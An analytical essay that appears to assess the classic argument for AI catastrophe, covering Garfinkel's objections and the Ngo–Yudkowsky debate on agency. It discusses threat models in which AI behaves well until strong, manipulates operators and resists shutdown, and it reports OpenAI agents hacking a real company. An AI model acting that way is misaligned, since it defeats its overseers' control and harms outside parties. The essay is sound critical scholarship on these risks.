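Garfinkel pointed out that generality comes in degrees, so human-level AI need not arrive all at once. The classic story makes most sense in a scenario that he called "brain in a box" in his interview with Lempel and colleagues. In this scenario, AI has little effect on the world until one system suddenly arrives with something like a complete human mind.

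Suppose that mental work falls into 100 kinds, and that AI systems outperform people at 20 of them in the first year, then at 35, 60, 85 and finally all 100 in the following years. By the last year, people have had four years of experience with systems that were superhuman at many things. They have seen those systems fail and may have used some to check others. If AI systems instead go from 5 kinds to 100 in one year, people have had hardly any of that experience. The word "general" describes the final system equally well in both cases, so the sudden jump is an extra assumption.

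Pessimists can point to Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees, which suggests that a modest change in a brain can open up a huge range of new skills at once. But evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, whereas companies train AI directly on the skills they can sell, so AI has a better chance of acquiring valuable skills one at a time.

Gradual progress also makes it harder to treat intelligence as a single quantity, as Bostrom's growth equation does. The feedback loop of AI improving AI depends on skill at AI research, which might be among the first 20 kinds of work on the list or the last.

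### The house-cleaning robot

Garfinkel's other objection is that giving a system goals and making it capable are largely one process. The orthogonality thesis can suggest instead that engineers first build a very intelligent machine and then choose its goal, with disaster following if they choose carelessly.

His example is a house-cleaning robot that engineers train with a hand-written reward for removing dust. The robot might throw away valuable things because they were dusty, or tear open a couch to get at the dust inside. Better training on the same reward would not make it a good house cleaner. To build a robot anyone would buy, the engineers have to find a way to teach it what people want from a clean house, so they can't make it capable first and work on its goals later.

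Dung's evidence for the orthogonality thesis seems to conflict with this. He notes that engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including one that has it drive in circles forever. But those systems mostly play games. Dung leaves open whether equally varied rewards could train a system to do a wide range of complex work in the real world. If they couldn't, broad ability would limit the goals a system could have. The dust robot suggests that it limits them somewhat, because a silly reward produces a robot that is useless for cleaning.

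Garfinkel accepted that the danger could remain even if this objection is right. The robot has to learn what people want well enough to be worth using, but it may still not want the same things. Its training might give it a goal that leads to good cleaning in every house where its makers test it, but to different behavior in situations they never tried. Since the robot would work, its makers would have no reason to hold it back. Its faults might also stay small while it was weak and become serious as it gained abilities, and companies might correct only the faults that customers noticed.

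This version of the argument does not assume a separate step in which someone gives the AI the wrong goal. It still has to explain why the remaining errors would be catastrophic rather than merely annoying, since a robot that folds towels the wrong way also has slightly wrong goals.

The way engineers now build language models also weakens Garfinkel's objection. A model gets much of its knowledge and skill from text before engineers train it to behave as a helpful assistant, so its abilities and goals are more separate than the house-cleaning robot's. But the model also learns a lot from the text about what people want, and the later training builds on that knowledge. Further training on hard tasks then changes the model's abilities and goals at the same time.

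### Replacing the vague term

Some pessimists have stopped relying on "general intelligence". In 2023, Rob Bensinger of MIRI stated his case in terms of "STEM-level AGI", an artificial general intelligence that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. A system could qualify even if it lacked charm, couldn't write good novels or didn't know a particular field.

This is an improvement, because it names the abilities that might let a machine build new technology that people couldn't resist. It is still somewhat vague, because if a system fails at physics, someone has to decide whether it lacks the capacity for physics or merely hasn't learned any. Scientific ability also may not be enough to defeat an opponent that controls the laboratories, the money and the power supply.

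Yudkowsky and Soares instead describe intelligence in their book as the work of predicting and steering the world. Their description covers every subject, but it doesn't specify how well a machine has to predict and steer, or in which subjects, before people lose control. Dung mentions a weaker requirement, which he credits partly to Carlsmith, that an AI be better than people in a few strategically important areas. Such an AI might overpower humanity without being superintelligent.

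If the requirement is a list of abilities, each step of the argument can have its own list:

| Step | Abilities it requires |
|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | Research and engineering in AI |
| It resists shutdown | Understanding its own situation and planning beyond its task |
| It behaves well until it is strong enough | Predicting what people will notice and how they will react |
| People can't stop it | Some mix of hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design |

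A general intelligence in the classic sense would have every ability in the table, so a writer who uses that term doesn't have to ask whether the abilities arrive together. The systems of 2026 give writers a reason to ask. OpenAI's agents broke into another company and kept working together for days, which most people couldn't do. METR's longest time horizons also show great skill, but they come mostly from software tasks. Neither result shows how well the same systems would persuade a government or run a factory. Even within one subject, a model's ability can be hard to determine, since Hägele and colleagues found that answers to the same question vary between attempts.

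Häggström defends the classic argument but treats intelligence as multidimensional. He counts a system as more intelligent than before only if it has improved in at least one respect and declined in none. By that standard, a system that is better at programming than a person but worse at judging people's motives is neither more nor less intelligent than the person, and the question of when AI will pass the human level has no single answer.

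Uneven abilities can make AI safer or more dangerous. A system that is very good at hacking but poor at predicting how people will react may give itself away early, as OpenAI's agents did. But if skill at AI research comes first, the feedback loop could start while the system's other abilities still seem too weak to worry about, and those abilities could then improve quickly. To predict which will happen, a pessimist needs evidence about the order in which the abilities in the table will arrive.

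## Can an informal concept of agency support a confident prediction?

Yudkowsky thinks that solving hard problems of any kind draws on the same underlying patterns, so a machine good enough at engineering will be close to having the skills to take over the world. He defended this view in September 2021 in text conversations with Richard Ngo, moderated by Nate Soares.

Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had a precise definition of the kind of thinking they were discussing. Ngo suggested that people might build AI that understands the world much better than humans do but is "significantly less agentic", and added that "agentic" was "quite underspecified". Yudkowsky still thought disaster was very likely on humanity's present course.

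He also asked readers not to summarize the conversations by naming one idea as his main argument. He said he talks about whatever the other person finds hard to accept, which in earlier years was often the orthogonality thesis. His points to Ngo are therefore replies to Ngo's doubts and don't show how much weight he gives each point.

### Red cars and blue cars

In their first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could be brilliant at mathematics or science without being good at pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars. He argued that if it drives them very well, it can almost certainly drive blue cars too, because the two problems are nearly the same. People might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability, so the training would be risky if driving blue cars were dangerous.

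The similarity between proving a theorem and manipulating a person is harder to see than the similarity between driving a red car and driving a blue one. Yudkowsky described both proving a theorem and manipulating a person as searches for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. He chose this awkward wording on purpose because he thought his usual terms had confused people.

Yudkowsky's evidence came mainly from human evolution. The brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars. Evolution never selected our ancestors for building nuclear power plants, yet selection for skills such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could build them. He also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific areas, but GPT-3 learned a wide range of skills with a simpler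 design than even Yudkowsky had expected.

Ngo thought that GPT-3 counted against both of them, since it could do some reasoning without being very agentic. He also thought evolution was a poor guide to AI. Humans evolved in harsh environments where they spent all day trying to survive, often in competition with each other. They also pass very little knowledge through their genes, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favors brains that can learn anything. Engineers don't train neural networks under either condition. Evolution has selected human brains very little for science, so Ngo expected a machine to match Einstein at science well before it matched people at seizing power.

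Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know how a skill works will imagine it as more separate from other skills than it is. Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also make people lump different skills together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that every conscious being could both see and hear. So even if Ngo doesn't understand the deep patterns, that alone doesn't show which way he is wrong.

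Yudkowsky thought some impressive skills were less dangerous than others. A system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, he thought, by memorizing huge numbers of shallow patterns and searching widely, without learning to think about anything else. He worried more about systems that do science, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments by predicting their consequences.

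Ngo thought that a system could have a little of this ability without having much. It might run experiments well for a few days and then forget what it was doing, as GPT-3 lost coherence over a long text. Yudkowsky answered that the amount matters less than the machinery it requires. Making a single mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have required nearly all the science and industry needed to make a million.

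In the Hugging Face break-in, agents used their hacking skills on a real company instead of a test target. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a system won't lack an ability just because nobody meant it to be used that way. But hacking a test target and hacking a real one are very similar tasks, so the incident doesn't show that training a system to prove theorems would also teach it to hack.

Ngo's prediction about the forgetful scientist hasn't been fairly tested either. He predicted only that AI systems wouldn't acquire long memories if nobody trained them to. METR's measurements show that AI systems now stay on track for much longer than GPT-3 could, but companies have deliberately trained them to do so.

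### Does a plan need a planner with goals?

Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans the way the brain recognizes objects, without choosing its outputs to achieve a goal. Yudkowsky replied, "You're asking for nonwet water!" He argued that a plan that works describes a route from the present to a particular result, so anything that reliably produces such plans is steering events toward a result. He calls this consequentialism, and he doesn't think the agent has to put it into words.

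His example was a cat, which catches mice from many different starting positions. Its brain may have no place where it compares ways to catch a mouse. But evolution shaped that brain and each failed hunt adjusted it slightly, so the cat's reactions all help it catch the mouse. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time, looking for a planner, could easily miss this.

He also imagined a broken time machine that emits whatever signals will in fact lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind and doesn't hate anyone, but it will emit a signal that kills its builders if that signal leads to the most paperclips. He wanted to show that a strong enough search is dangerous even when nothing resembling a desire guides it.

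Soares tried to clarify the point by comparing an effective plan to a laser. The steps of the plan reinforce each other, just as the light waves in a laser are in step, which keeps the beam strong over a long distance. A plan to trade five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges works against itself. A plan that could reliably change the course of history would also have to correct for obstacles, much like a laser that refocused itself in fog and aimed again after hitting a mirror. But people who switch off an AI are like the fog, and people who change its goal are like the mirror, so its makers are asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except their own interference. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy.

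Ngo distinguished between reasoning about consequences and choosing one's actions for their consequences. Suppose an AI describes the best plan for any imaginary situation someone gives it. It predicts what each plan would lead to, but it doesn't choose its words to bring anything about. Yudkowsky agreed that this idea makes sense and such a system might be somewhat safer. But he thought it was one line of code away from the dangerous kind, because someone only has to give it the real situation. He also doubted that training would produce exactly this system, and warned that a plan that would kill its users in an imaginary case might also kill them in a real one.

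This is a good argument against trusting the planner's output, but it doesn't show that the planner would resist being switched off. The planner corrects for obstacles only inside the plan it is describing, and it would take a new target from its next user, as would the language model that advised on an election. Soares acknowledged that we can know a plan is like a laser without knowing where it points.

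Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that 1 percent would be fatal, because an AI able to design microscopic machines would need very little time to work out that some action would kill its operators. He added that the AI might not divide its work this way, since both parts are ways of getting to the result.

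### The Apollo program as evidence

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far such abilities carry over to new situations. Ngo thought that evolution had fitted human goal-seeking to an earlier environment, so people could use it in a new one only if the two were very similar or if they reflected on what they were doing. Yudkowsky said this was false. He thought that although the human brain is large, the pattern that makes its parts work together is simple, and that a simple pattern can apply to cases that look very different.

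For example, a child who has memorized every sum up to ten can't add 27 and 18, but one who understands addition can add numbers of any size, and can add apples or money.

When Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory, Yudkowsky said that the Apollo program was much deeper evidence. Evolution trained humans to survive on the savanna, he said, and "they also go to the moon".

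Apollo is strong evidence that some problem-solving ability works far outside the conditions that produced it, but weaker evidence about utility. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the program, with different aims and under a government that set the budget. They overcame many technical obstacles, but NASA canceled the last three planned landings in 1970 as money grew short. The program could solve hard problems without treating the officials who ended it as one more obstacle. A pessimist can fairly reply that the people involved cared about other things and had no power to defy the government. But this explains the difference by what people wanted and what power they had, which their problem-solving ability doesn't determine.

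### Does a messy world weaken the argument?

Ngo thought that Yudkowsky's claims "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". He saw a precedent in Yudkowsky's early writing about AI, which had concentrated on machines that improve themselves, but AI then advanced rapidly because people trained neural networks with far more computing power. Ngo granted that self-improvement was a powerful idea but complained that Yudkowsky had paid too little attention to how such ideas get messier in the real world.

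Yudkowsky answered that we learn little from calling the world messy unless we also learn which way our predictions will be wrong. Ngo thought we do learn this, because messiness predictably makes an abstraction less relevant to what happens.

Yudkowsky explained his mistake differently. Suppose a company's founders worry about whether their app can handle a million users, but the company fails because they can't hire enough programmers to build it. The founders were right that serving a million users is difficult, but they were worrying about the wrong problem. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks he was right about what a sufficiently capable AI could do by improving itself, but he overlooked that AI could first advance quickly in a more boring way.

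Ngo replied that a forecast based on self-improvement also had to assume that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. That assumption was false, so the forecast was wrong even though the idea behind it was sound. The argument from consequentialism to extinction needs a similar assumption. Ngo added that if people in 2008 had learned that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AI risk, even without knowing what the revolution was.

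Yudkowsky accepted that another surprise was possible, but he compared expecting one that would save us to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched. He put the chance that a "miracle" would save humanity below 10 percent, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 95 percent if consequentialism turns out to be as important as Yudkowsky thinks, and that there is a 30 percent chance that something else matters more. If the risk in that second case is 50 percent, the total risk is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50, or about 82 percent. If it is also 95 percent, the total stays at 95 percent. So a pessimist can allow for surprises and stay just as confident only by arguing that the surprising futures are equally dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks there are many ways to fail, but that argument is separate from the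 one about consequentialism.

Events since 2021 have fit Ngo's picture somewhat better. Soares summarized Yudkowsky as fairly confident that humanity wouldn't move slowly through a stage between shallow pattern-matching and laser-like planning. The time horizons METR measured grew through a long series of models, many of which were useful without being able to take over anything. But Yudkowsky replied to Soares's summary that such a stage was allowed and that he would have no grounds to complain if it happened, so this outcome can't count heavily against his view.

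### What does the theory rule out?

A theory that is compatible with almost any outcome gives little support to confident forecasts, so Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky compared it to the theory that evolution shaped human psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. Although this was already common knowledge, Yudkowsky argued that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it, and that people could just as easily have enjoyed rolling down hills. Ngo agreed that evolution explains such facts, but said that people also misapply evolutionary psychology, and that it is hard to tell when they do without asking for advance predictions.

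Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general problem-solvers to learn from, natural selection and humans. He argued that anyone who refuses to draw conclusions from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it.

He also compared people who propose safe designs for powerful AI to inventors of perpetual motion machines. When someone refutes one design, the inventor makes a more complicated one, until the inventor can no longer follow the refutation. In his analogy, an engineer who thinks thermodynamics applies only to the idealized engine in a textbook might ask why his own engine has to obey it.

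The textbook engine is a Carnot engine, named after the French physicist Sadi Carnot. A heat engine produces work as heat flows from something hot to something cold, and a Carnot engine produces as much as possible:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

Kelvins measure temperature from absolute zero. An engine running between 500 and 300 kelvins can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40 percent, of its heat into work. If an inventor claims 50 percent for such an engine, we can be sure that something is wrong without looking inside it.

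One reader of the transcript said that if someone showed him an engine that seemed to beat the Carnot limit, he would look for a hidden source of energy before he doubted thermodynamics. Another corrected him, pointing out that the limit applies only to heat engines. An electric motor can be over 90 percent efficient without breaking any physical law. So a physicist can specify which machines the limit covers, what to measure and what result is impossible.

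Yudkowsky's claims about AI are weaker than the claim that perpetual motion is impossible. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence ruled out "very very little". He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. His claims are about what the first methods people discover are likely to produce. He also said that if the question were a matter of thermodynamics, he would simply tell people they couldn't build such a machine, and there would be no debate. The comparison with perpetual motion therefore makes his opponents sound more obviously mistaken than his view implies.

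He did give one fairly definite example. He doesn't think people can get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, without the world ending. He expects that the first system able to do this will be a laser-like planner that its makers can't control. This prediction could turn out to be false, but testing it requires building the kind of system he warns against.

Some readers thought Ngo was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. One argued that a theory can follow so directly from well-established facts that we don't need to wait for it to make new predictions. For example, the conservation of energy follows from the fact that the laws of physics don't change over time. A doubter would have to find a flaw in the derivation or show that the laws do change. Likewise, the reader thought anyone who rejects Yudkowsky's comparison between evolution and AI training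 should identify a specific difference that undermines it.

Ngo replied that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. People also claim to have deep theories that connect AI with capitalism or cultural evolution, and nobody should accept all of these by default. He compared applying expected utility to AI with applying fluid dynamics to the economy. Money flows, and markets can be turbulent, but the connection is more a suggestive metaphor than a theory.

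Yudkowsky then argued that expected utility is more like calculus than like the theory of gravity. In his analogy, Newton had to show that the planets moved as his equations implied, but didn't have to show that calculus was powerful. Yudkowsky therefore thought Ngo should ask how we know that real AI systems will approximate the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was definite enough for anything to approximate it, and that he wanted predictions because they help separate definite ideas from metaphors.

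Yudkowsky's question is the right one to ask about a well-defined theory. Newton could answer it because astronomers had measured where the planets were. The corresponding measurement for an AI would require a list of the outcomes it cares about. Without restrictions on that list, some utility function will fit any behavior.

### Checking the prices inside a cell

The commenter who made the prediction about bacteria did specify the list. In effect, it should be possible to assign a value to every substance in the cell so that no reaction the cell runs uses up more value than it produces.

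Suppose one reaction uses a unit of fuel to turn substance A into substance B, and another turns B back into A without recovering any fuel. If A is worth 3 and a unit of fuel is worth 1, the first reaction is worthwhile only if B is worth at least 4, but then the second reaction loses at least 1. No prices can justify running both, as long as fuel is worth anything. A wasteful loop could be much harder to spot in a cell with hundreds of reactions, but a biologist could measure which reactions were running and calculate whether any set of prices would justify running them all.

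The commenter also sketched a version with uncertainty, which distinguishes expected utility from ordinary efficiency. An organism that stores resources should value each one by its worth in every future the organism might face, weighted by how likely that future is. Suppose one stored substance is worth 10 in a famine and 2 otherwise, and another is worth 6 in a famine and 2 otherwise. If the chance of famine is 25 percent, the first is worth 4 today and the second is worth 3. An organism that valued the first at 4 and the second at 5 would be acting as if famine were 25 percent likely when it stored one and 75 percent likely when it stored the other.

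This resembles the limit on heat engines, because it specifies what to measure and which results shouldn't occur. It also has exceptions, and the commenter expected many of them in cell signaling, where a cell may burn energy to respond quickly or to keep a concentration steady. Biologists would then have to count speed and information as valuable too. If they could add a new kind of value whenever the prices didn't fit, the theory could never fail the test. The commenter guards against this by being willing to count an unexplained exception against the theory.

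Ngo called this a very useful example and wanted more like it. The commenter had not seen any experimental results for the prediction. Even if it is confirmed, it will mostly show that evolution makes bacteria use resources efficiently. The commenter distinguishes trading off resources at consistent rates from steering toward goals, and thinks a system with plenty of resources can steer well while wasting a lot. We would need a different test to learn whether a capable AI would steer toward some distant outcome.

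### Working without a definition

In 2021, nobody had a definition of agency that would settle the argument, and pessimists can point out that people often make progress before they have definitions. Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018) is a fictional dialogue set in a world where people have rockets but don't understand gravity. Some researchers worry that a rocket aimed at the Moon won't reach it, so they study an imaginary cannonball fired so fast that it circles the Earth forever. When a visitor objects that real rockets aren't cannonballs, they reply that they are trying to become less confused about how things move.

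The story is a good defense of research on simplified problems. It also shows how someone can be confident without a theory. If the engineers simply point a rocket at the Moon, they will almost certainly miss, and nobody needs an exact theory of orbits to see that a small moving target is hard to hit by luck. But this confidence depends on the target being small. The pessimists would need to show that good outcomes are similarly rare among the AI systems that companies are likely to build, and their claims about agency are supposed to help establish that.

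Temperature is a better historical example for them. People used thermometers for about two centuries before physicists had a satisfactory definition of temperature. Carnot argued in 1824 that no engine could be more efficient than his ideal one, whose efficiency depended only on the temperatures it ran between. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used this result to define an absolute temperature scale in 1848. So Carnot made a confident and correct claim about what engines can't do before one of its main terms had a precise definition.

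Other vague ideas have failed, including the "vital force". In the early nineteenth century, many chemists believed that living things contained this force, and that chemists couldn't make the substances found in living bodies without it. In 1828, Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance in urine, from ordinary laboratory chemicals. Believers could still say that the vital force was whatever made living things different from dead ones, which was hard to refute but didn't predict anything. Anyone can tell a living dog from a dead one, so the idea had plenty of clear examples. Clear examples therefore aren't enough to make a vague concept reliable.

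### A test for vague terms

A vague term does not harm an argument if the argument works for every reasonable precise meaning of the term, used consistently throughout.

The vague term "temperature" was good enough for some claims but not for others. Early thermometers used mercury, alcohol or air, and two that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water could disagree by several degrees in between. But they agreed about which of two ordinary objects was hotter, and Carnot's claim required little more than that. The term was too vague to support a claim that a bath was exactly halfway between freezing and boiling, because that could be true on one thermometer and false on another.

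Only reasonable meanings of "agency" count when testing whether a prediction about agents holds. A definition that includes rocks or excludes people is unreasonable because it gets clear cases wrong. People could reject a water thermometer for the same reason, since water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees Celsius and the thermometer would read higher at 0 degrees than at 4. "Vital force" fails the test because its precise meanings made the claims about it either false or empty.

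Ngo and Yudkowsky's "agentic" has at least four reasonable meanings, and the argument needs two things from whichever one we choose. Machines that solve very hard problems must be agentic in that sense, and machines that are agentic in that sense must resist people who try to stop them:

| Meaning of "agentic" | Must a machine that solves very hard problems be agentic in this sense? | Would such a machine resist people? |
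|---|---|---|
| Its plans work despite obstacles | Almost by definition | Not unless it carries out the plan and treats people as obstacles |
| It searches widely for plans | Probably | Not necessarily, since it might only answer questions |
| It chooses its own actions to bring about some result | Not necessarily, though companies are building such machines | Often, if being stopped would prevent the result and it has no rule against resisting |
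| It maximizes a utility function over the distant future | Nobody knows | Almost always, if it can |

The easier it is to show that a capable machine must be agentic, the harder it is to show that an agentic machine must resist. No row gives a clear yes to both questions, so the argument fails the test for this term. Using the first row to answer one question and the last row to answer the other would be equivocating.

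Failing the test doesn't show that the conclusion is false. A pessimist can choose a single meaning and defend both answers for it. The third row is the most promising, because companies are already building agents and may build ones whose results depend on not being stopped. But the forecast would depend on what those agents are trying to achieve and whether training gives them a reliable rule against resisting, and we can't infer either from how well they solve problems.

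Yudkowsky's replies to Ngo suggest another defense, that in practice the meanings are too close for the differences to protect anyone. One line of code would make his imaginary planner plan for the real world, and a program that repeatedly carried out its suggestions would make it an agent. The example of the red and blue cars makes the same point about skills. If this is right, a machine in the second row will soon be in the third, whatever its makers intended.

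Researchers can study this claim about how easily systems move from one row to the next without first agreeing on what "agentic" means. They could train a model on difficult problems unrelated to shutdown and check whether it becomes more likely to get around a stop command as it improves. They could also teach it to stop when told, train it further on hard tasks, and check whether it still does. Yudkowsky would object that a system able to end the world might behave differently from the weaker systems that researchers can safely test. That possibility limits what such experiments could establish, but his evidence from humans and natural selection has a similar limit, because neither is an AI system trained by present methods.
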